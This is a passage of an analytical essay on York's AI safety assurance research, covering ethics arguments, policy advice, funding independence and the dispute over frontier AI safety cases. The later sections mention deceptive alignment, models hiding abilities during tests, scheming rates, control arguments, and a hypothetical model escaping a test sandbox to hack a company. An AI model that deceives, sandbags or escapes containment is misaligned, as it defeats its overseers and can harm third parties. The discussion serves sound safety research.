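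| 3. Autonomy | The service does not manipulate or deceive people, ignore what matters to them, or deprive them of consent or physical control | A lone passenger at night may not want the car to pick up a drunk stag party | Consultation on what the car should take into account; information that supports informed consent; checks that people can stop the car, or that it can stop itself safely |

The fourth step, justice, combines the three matrices. It is much stricter than an ordinary cost-benefit analysis because it rules out some arrangements however large the total benefit. No group may bear only risk, and anyone who bears risk for a minimal benefit must receive compensation. If taxi drivers lose their jobs and get nothing, the city should not deploy the service, even if thousands of passengers would gain. The developer must then check that the service does not entrench existing inequalities,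 for example by being inaccessible to disabled passengers or by forcing poorer residents to go further for affordable transport.

Finally, specialists and representatives of the affected groups discuss what remains, using reflective equilibrium, a procedure Porter and colleagues borrow from the philosopher John Rawls. The participants go back and forth between their intuitions about the case, general ethical principles, and technical, legal or financial facts, and propose changes until everybody can accept the result without an unpalatable compromise. For the robo-taxi, they might agree to publish air-quality data and review the service if the air gets worse, to redesign streets for vulnerable pedestrians, and to retrain taxi drivers.

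Transparency supports all four steps. People can challenge the argument only if they have enough true, relevant and understandable information about the system and its makers' decisions.

A neat diagram risks making a contested value judgement look like an engineering result. The argument depends mostly on words such as "undue", "tolerable" and "equitable", and reasonable people disagree about all of them. Porter and colleagues respond to a related criticism from a writer named Munn, who called ethical principles for AI meaningless, isolated from engineering practice and toothless. They reply that they define their contested terms, make trade-offs an explicit part of the argument, and intend the pattern to support human judgement, not as a checklist. To stop rich or powerful participants from dominating, they recommend strong representation for the most vulnerable groups and an independent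 party, such as an ethicist, to keep the discussion honest.

This answers the charge of hiding value judgements well, since a critic can at least point to the box where the judgement was made. It does less to settle who should make the judgement. If the taxi drivers reject retraining as inadequate, either they have a veto or somebody must declare their objection unreasonable. Porter and colleagues do not say who has that authority, and an ethicist chosen and paid by the developer would be a poor candidate.

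Deciding whom to count poses a similar problem. Porter and colleagues ask whether the matrices should include the people who mine the raw materials, or future generations, and warn that a narrow scope can become "wilful myopia". They leave this question open, along with how to measure psychological harm or constraints on autonomy. Their example is imaginary, and they left real cases to the next stage of the research.

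Porter was a research fellow in the AAIP in November 2023. An undated University of York page also lists her on the leadership team of SAINTS, the university's doctoral training centre for AI safety, which Habli directs. Her exact post in late 2026 is unclear.

### Advice to government and industry

McDermid's outside work has brought him into contact with both the makers and the regulators of autonomous systems. By the time of the responsibility project, he had advised the British driverless-car company FiveAI and appeared as an expert witness in several cases about the safety of complex systems. York's profile of him lists FiveAI as a client but does not describe the advice.

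In January 2019 he argued in *The Conversation* that nobody should expect autonomous vehicles to be moral agents, a position Porter and her co-authors later took on AI in general. On 17 June 2019, according to the Centre for Assuring Autonomy, the Secretary of State for Work and Pensions confirmed his appointment as a non-executive director of the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator. He has since left the board. He has also advised the HSE on its strategy for assuring and regulating AI.

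Two days after that appointment, the AAIP welcomed an announcement by the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, that work could begin on a safety assurance scheme for highly automated driving. According to the University of York, McDermid advised both the Commission and the Department for Transport on the safety and ethics of introducing self-driving vehicles.

In August 2022 the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, then a government advisory body, published *Responsible Innovation in Self-Driving Vehicles*. York credits McDermid and Jack Stilgoe of University College London with shaping its recommendations. This credit is the clearest sign of McDermid's influence on transport policy in these years, but it comes from his own university and doesn't separate his contribution from Stilgoe's.

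The Department for Transport later gave McDermid two formal roles. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Centre Director joins the Department for Transport's College of Experts* (2024) reported on 29 May 2024 that he was one of 45 outside specialists who would support the department's chief scientific adviser. On 18 June 2026, the University of York's *John McDermid appointed to Department for Transport's Science Advisory Council* (2026) announced that he had joined the council, which gives strategic advice, looks ahead to new technology and challenges the department's work. These appointments show that the department values his expertise, but they don't establish whether ministers followed his advice.

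Habli has worked more with engineers and clinicians than with ministries. Since his fellowship with the health service, he has kept working with NHS England on the safety of AI in healthcare. He has also co-led research with engineers at NASA and Jaguar Land Rover. According to the University of York's *Prof Ibrahim Habli*, he ran a master's course in automotive safety funded by Jaguar Land Rover from 2016 to 2018, and before that a course on gas turbine control funded by Rolls-Royce.

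He has also served on safety committees at the British Standards Institution, the American engineering body IEEE, the aviation bodies EUROCAE and RTCA, and MISRA, which sets rules for writing safety-critical software. Committee work can matter more than a published paper because companies often have to follow a standard to sell a product. Shakir Laher, a York doctoral student and former NHS Digital safety engineer, wrote sections of BS 30440, the British standard for validating AI in healthcare.

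### Independence

York's researchers advise regulators on how to judge AI systems while developing methods for judging them and working with firms that build them. Their largest funder is a charity, Lloyd's Register Foundation, rather than a developer. The Foundation puts its grant at £13.9m for 2017 to 2028 (*Centre for Assuring Autonomy*). McDermid has held the Foundation's Chair of Safety since January 2024.

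Some individual projects have closer commercial ties. The driverless-car company Wayve and the medical AI company Ufonia were partners in the responsibility project, and the partners were to take "a leading role" in defining and running the case studies that would test the method. Ernest Lim leads Ufonia's science team and is chief investigator on joint grants between Ufonia and York. He is also a research student at York, where he studies the safety of autonomous clinical consultations. BAE Systems funds a doctorate on safety cases by one of its engineers, Jane Fenn.

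These arrangements have advantages. Researchers who never see how a company works will probably produce methods that its engineers can't use, and the Nimrod's safety case failed partly because the people who wrote it had too little contact with those who flew and maintained the aircraft. But an assurance argument is supposed to persuade outsiders, and a firm that helps to choose the test cases may avoid the awkward ones, even unintentionally.

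There are some safeguards. Public research money paid for the responsibility project. A panel of outside experts in law, ethics and engineering was to advise it, though some of its members came from Jaguar Land Rover, NASA and Lloyd's Register Foundation. The group names its funders in its papers and declares competing interests in the medical ones. York publishes its guidance for free, so critics can examine it. The Centre describes itself as independent, and York describes the transport department's Science Advisory Council the same way, but neither announcement of McDermid's transport roles mentions a rule for handling conflicts of interest.

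The published conclusions are also some evidence of independence. Developers would be unlikely to sponsor the argument that they should share more of the liability for harm to patients, or that a robo-taxi firm should not operate until displaced drivers receive compensation. The conclusions are weaker evidence about the group's private advice, which outsiders cannot read. A public list of each client, what it paid and what York's researchers recommended would make that advice much easier to judge.

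## 2024 to 2026: the new Centre, the BIG argument and the dispute over frontier AI

The CfAA opened on 3 April 2024 and continued the partnership between York and Lloyd's Register Foundation. McDermid remained director, with Habli as research director. Habli also heads the £16.2m SAINTS doctoral centre. MacIntosh, who had run the AAIP's operations, became director of strategic programmes and looks after the Centre's finances, governance and partnerships.

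Two senior appointments broadened the Centre's expertise. Simon Burton, chair of systems safety and business lead, took his doctorate at York and then spent several decades managing research and consulting teams at firms including Mercedes and Bosch. He also led work on ISO PAS 8800, an international specification on AI safety in road vehicles. In September 2024 the Centre announced on its *Blog* the arrival of Mark Sujan as chair in safety science. He specialises in human factors, the study of how people work with equipment and with each other, which the AAIP's demonstrator projects had largely neglected. In August 2026 the University of York still listed McDermid, Habli, Burton and MacIntosh as the leadership team, with Sujan among the academic staff.

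The Centre also had to deal with large language models, which the group had not designed its methods for. AMLAS is meant for models trained for a known task, but a large language model can respond to almost any request, and its makers don't know everywhere that customers will use it. In April 2025 the Centre announced new funding to study how frontier AI could be used safely in fully autonomous driving.

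### The BIG argument

*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025), by Habli, Hawkins, Paterson, Philippa Ryan, Yan Jia, Sujan and McDermid, proposed one structure for both kinds of model. BIG stands for "balanced, integrated and grounded". The title of Lloyd's Register Foundation's *World first comprehensive safety argument to assure AI* is a large claim for what is mostly a combination of the group's earlier methods, though the combination is useful.

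A balanced argument weighs safety against other ethical principles, such as privacy and fairness, openly and with the people affected. One example is a robot that helps people with limited mobility dress at home. It has to monitor a partly undressed user, and a support team can check on it remotely. Closer monitoring may make the user safer but reduce their privacy, so the developers have to justify the compromise.

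An integrated argument connects ethical, engineering and technical claims, so a reader can trace a patient safety risk down to a decision about training a model. A grounded argument follows established safety engineering practices, including starting from hazards, specifying the setting and matching effort to risk.

| Part of the argument | What the developers must show | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
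| Ethics | The benefits, remaining risks and limits on people's autonomy are fairly distributed | PRAISE |
| System safety | The whole system stays sufficiently safe inside and outside its intended operating context | SACE |
| Purpose-specific model | A model trained for one task meets the safety requirements that the system places on it | AMLAS |
| General-purpose model | The model's capabilities do not cause unacceptable outcomes | New in 2025 |

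The ethics argument is at the top. One or more system arguments support it, and arguments about the models inside each system support those in turn.

The best worked example concerns an AI system for treating sepsis, like the one Habli, Lawton and Porter discussed in 2020. It recommends doses of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. A sudden change of dose can cause dangerously low or high blood pressure, or disturb the heart's rhythm. The researchers counted any change of more than 0.75 micrograms per kilogram per minute as sudden. Across the same 2,160 cases, doctors made such a change 60 times (3%), but the system recommended one 756 times (35%).

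The researchers then gave the system information about the relative change in dose and added a penalty to the function it minimises during training. The penalty is λ × max(|V| − 0.75, 0), where V is the change in dose and λ sets the penalty's weight. The penalty is therefore zero for a change of 0.7 and λ for a change of 1.75. After retraining, the system recommended a sudden change in 170 cases (8%).

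Here a clinical hazard leads directly to a term in the training code, which is what Habli and colleagues mean by traceability. The example is weaker as evidence of safety. The researchers scored the system on the same threshold they had used for the penalty in training, and it still recommended sudden changes almost three times as often as the doctors made them. The figures also do not show that patients would do better.

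Intensive care is another example of why the setting matters. Standard procedure requires nurses to have a written prescription before giving a drug, but in an emergency a busy doctor may tell them to give it before the prescription is written. An AI system that insisted on an electronic prescription would follow the official rule but could delay urgent treatment.

The wildfire satellite must raise no more false alarms than an existing alert service, which averages 52 a month. This limit partly answers the question of how much evidence is enough. It is easier to defend than the illustrative accuracy of 0.93 in AMLAS because it at least compares the new system with what firefighters already have.

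General-purpose models are harder to fit into this approach, because York's engineers think safety depends on the setting and these models are not built for a particular one. As a compromise, Habli and colleagues argue that developers should establish with high confidence that a model does not exhibit behaviours that are worrying in any setting, such as hiding abilities during tests or undermining human oversight. The safety assessment proper starts once somebody chooses a use for the model. A company that builds a language model into a medical assistant would therefore need one safety argument about the model and another about the assistant.

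This is a sensible division of labour, but the medical company may have to rely on evidence it cannot inspect. *What's Your Context* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2025) accepts that the way these components are developed can be too complex for established assurance methods. Habli and colleagues also concede that designing for safety is perhaps one of the hardest objectives with frontier models, and suggest concentrating on the design of the systems that use them.

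*Assuring the safe deployment of AI-enabled robotics in industrial contexts* (Hawkins and McDermid, May 2026) presents the BIG argument to manufacturers, with examples that include autonomous factory vehicles and humanoid robots. For a factory vehicle, the argument would require the makers to justify the risk to workers around it, specify what it does when it leaves its normal area, and show that its software detects people well enough. A humanoid robot controlled by a general-purpose model would also need the fourth part of the argument. Hawkins and McDermid describe assurance as a foundation for adopting robots rather than a barrier to innovation. That is easier for industry to accept than PRAISE's rule that some profitable systems should not be deployed at all.

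### The dispute over alignment safety cases

The fourth part of the BIG argument borrows its structure from work by AI safety researchers outside York. A year later, in March 2026, Habli, Shaun Feakins and the lawyer Phillip Morgan criticised that body of work in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. They call it the "alignment safety case" literature, meaning safety cases written by AI developers and alignment researchers about frontier AI.

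The founding work is *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024). Under its approach, a developer can argue that a model cannot cause a catastrophe, that controls would prevent one, that the model can be trusted not to cause one, or that a credible AI adviser is overseeing it. Clymer and colleagues rate sixteen example arguments on how soon developers could make them, how much confidence they could give, and whether they would still work for very powerful systems. Monitoring the model is among the highest-rated, but none of the sixteen gets full marks. Clymer and colleagues say strong arguments for very powerful systems will probably need further research.

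Feakins, Habli and Morgan object mainly to the focus on release. They think it leads developers to argue that a model is safe because tests of the finished product found nothing wrong. Aircraft engines, they argue, are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout the design, and testing an engine by firing birds at it is only one step. For a frontier model, the equivalent would include explaining what the developers removed from the training data and whether, before building the model, they considered the risks of an architecture whose reasoning people cannot read.

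A commenter on *Safety Cases Explained*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, took the opposite view, preferring a plane with many successful test flights to one whose designers merely argue that they have thought of everything. But a hundred flights without a crash show, with 95% confidence, only that the crash rate is below about 3% for flights like those in the tests, and no airline could operate on that basis. The commenter then asked for both kinds of evidence, including flights through birds and terrible weather, which is close to York's position.

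York's second complaint is about which hazards count. Clymer and colleagues define a catastrophe by thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. Feakins, Habli and Morgan ask whether a badly specified goal, a well-known hazard in AI, should count only if it could do that much harm, and who decides. A threshold is a legitimate way to limit one document's scope, but a developer who looks only for catastrophes may miss smaller failures with the same cause.

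York's own treatment of catastrophe leaves out a tolerable probability of human extinction, which a regulator would need to set. Risk assessment usually combines the probability of a harm with its severity. If the severity of extinction is infinite, then a one-in-a-billion chance and a one-in-ten chance are both infinitely bad. Feakins, Habli and Morgan turn to the British principle that risks should be "as low as reasonably practicable", which lets the people responsible stop when the cost of further precautions would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. But no finite cost is disproportionate to avoiding an infinite loss, so under this principle, no one could ever release a model that had any chance of causing extinction.

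Its case study is a GSN diagram whose top goal is that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. The argument then divides into two hazardous events. One is deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' aims while pursuing different ones, and the other concerns capabilities relevant to weapons of mass destruction. For each, the developers must give evidence of controls during development, at deployment and afterwards. A reader could quickly see if the developers had plenty of test results but nothing about training.

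They must also record what risk remains. Feakins, Habli and Morgan cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, that reduced a model's rate of scheming from over 10% to under 1%. Someone at the company still has to decide whether to accept the remaining risk.

The evidence in the diagram comes from published research on various systems, so the diagram illustrates an argument but does not assure any particular model. The diagram's top goal is also the kind that Haddon-Cave distrusted.

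Alignment researchers have good replies to some of York's criticism. Engineers design a turbine piece by piece, but a frontier model's behaviour comes out of training, so tests of the finished model are often the most direct evidence available. If a model really cannot do something dangerous, it cannot do it in any setting, including those its developers never thought of. Clymer and colleagues chose to focus on release and said that others could adapt their framework to decisions about training.

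Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute have since gone further in considering development. Hilton, Buhl and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Cases: A Scalable Approach to Frontier AI Safety*, discuss steps during development and consider how far current training encourages deception. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, base much of their argument on how developers train the model. The wider literature is also varied. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists arguments from formal risk analysis and recognised standards alongside arguments from capability. Feakins, Habli and Morgan reply that the institute's treatment of development is thin, and that a separate safety case for early training would hide how the stages affect one another. They are probably right about the second point but somewhat overstate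 the first.

They also argue that alignment researchers cannot justify safety cases by pointing to nuclear power and aviation unless they adopt those industries' techniques. This argument is logically sound. But Habli and colleagues had admitted that industries adopt safety cases on "face validity", without conclusive evidence that they work, so alignment researchers would not lose much by giving up the comparison.

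In *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, objects to the safety case format itself. He argues that it has bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. A company trying to prove its model safe has an incentive to look for evidence that it is, whereas a company writing a risk report can conclude that the danger is high.

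Feakins, Habli and Morgan answer that this criticism applies to bad safety cases, or "paper safety", and that a good one gathers evidence about risk throughout development. Safety engineers gave much the same convenient answer after the Nimrod crash. Feakins and her colleagues also reject a suggestion by Clymer and colleagues that regulators review "risk cases" alongside safety cases, on the grounds that risk cases were meant to replace safety cases and the Ministry of Defence turned them down. That history doesn't show that reviewing both would fail to reduce confirmation bias. A risk report seems the better way to tell the public how dangerous a model is, but a safety case is more useful when somebody has to approve a particular use, because the company has to explain why its evidence is sufficient.

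A focus on release also leaves out harm during development. Suppose a developer tests a model's hacking skills in what should be a sealed simulation, but a mistake leaves the simulation connected to the internet, and the model breaks into a real company's network. A safety case that only justified releasing the model to customers would not cover this. One that started with the hazards of development could, if the developers thought to ask what happens when the test environment is not isolated. This hypothetical example does not come from Feakins, Habli and Morgan, but it supports their case for assurance throughout a system's life.

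### McDermid's advice on frontier AI

McDermid was a senior adviser on the first edition of the International AI Safety Report, prepared for the Seoul summit of May 2024. He also contributed to the edition that its chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, presented in Paris in February 2025. According to Lloyd's Register Foundation, he reviewed the British government's paper on frontier AI and gave evidence to a House of Lords committee. None of York's accounts describes what he changed in the international report. Feakins, Habli and Morgan point out that the report takes its definition of safety cases from Clymer and colleagues and a similar paper, so it included the approach they now criticise despite his involvement.

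McDermid made his most detailed public comments after the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, graded six leading developers in December 2024. Hardin (2024) announced the grades in *AI Safety Index Released*. No company scored above a C, and every safety framework got D+ or below. In *CfAA Director responds to review of AI safety practices*, McDermid (2024) said he was not surprised, because the frameworks emphasised "post development testing" over "design for safety".

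He treated general-purpose tools and AI in physical systems differently. For online tools, he thought evaluating models for broad harms was "the only realistic approach", and whether design for safety could help was a research question. This view concedes a significant point to the alignment researchers and is more cautious than Habli's position in 2026.

Where AI controls a vehicle or machine, McDermid wanted several layers of protection, so that no single failure could kill someone. He argued that verifiable engineered controls should come first, with human monitoring as a weaker backup, and that the protective layers should not rely on frontier AI. His example, which SAIF Systems was developing, was a drone flown by a language model, with conventional software to keep it out of no-fly zones. York's staff page lists the company among the firms McDermid has advised, but his article does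 not mention the connection.

McDermid's distinction does not work well for software agents, which could do serious damage without controlling anything physical, such as by breaking into a company's network. Layers of protection should still help, for example by restricting which systems an agent can reach. But it is harder to set boundaries on everything an agent might do on a computer network than to mark a no-fly zone on a map.

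The ratings have barely improved. According to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index*, none of the nine companies graded in summer 2026 scored above a C+. Anthropic came first, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The grades cover governance and transparency as well as technical risk assessment, so they are only a rough guide to how safely a model behaves.

McDermid (2025), in *AI Action Summit shows safe AI is a global problem*, was more optimistic after the Paris summit. He repeated the computer scientist Wendy Hall's remark that trust comes from keeping commitments, and noted that AI companies had published theirs but had yet to show how they would keep them. Still, he thought the event had reinforced the growing recognition of safety engineering. *France's AI Action Summit*, by the American think tank CSIS, describes a clear shift from safety towards adoption and investment.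 McDermid's view may differ because he spoke on a panel about trust and governance and exchanged ideas with people from four national AI safety institutes. CSIS gives the better account of what the French government wanted.

In *Is AI breaking democracy?* (June 2026), McDermid proposed a national institute to support all of Britain's major regulators. It would make their approaches more consistent and give other countries one place to go when harmonising rules. He thought good regulation could encourage economic growth, but admitted that controlling AI and promoting it may conflict.

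York's own work suggests the best objection to McDermid's proposed institute. If safety depends on the setting, the people who regulate hospitals, railways or aircraft have most of the necessary knowledge, and a central institute might draw experts away from them to write general guidance. Its mistakes would also spread to every regulator at once, which safety engineers call a common cause failure. The proposal partly answers this objection, because the institute would support the regulators rather than replace them. The case for it is strongest for general-purpose models, since it would be wasteful for every regulator to evaluate the same model separately. But the AI Security Institute already does some of that work, and McDermid does not explain how the two bodies would divide it. York would be an obvious candidate to host or advise a new institute, so the proposal needs support from people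 with less to gain.
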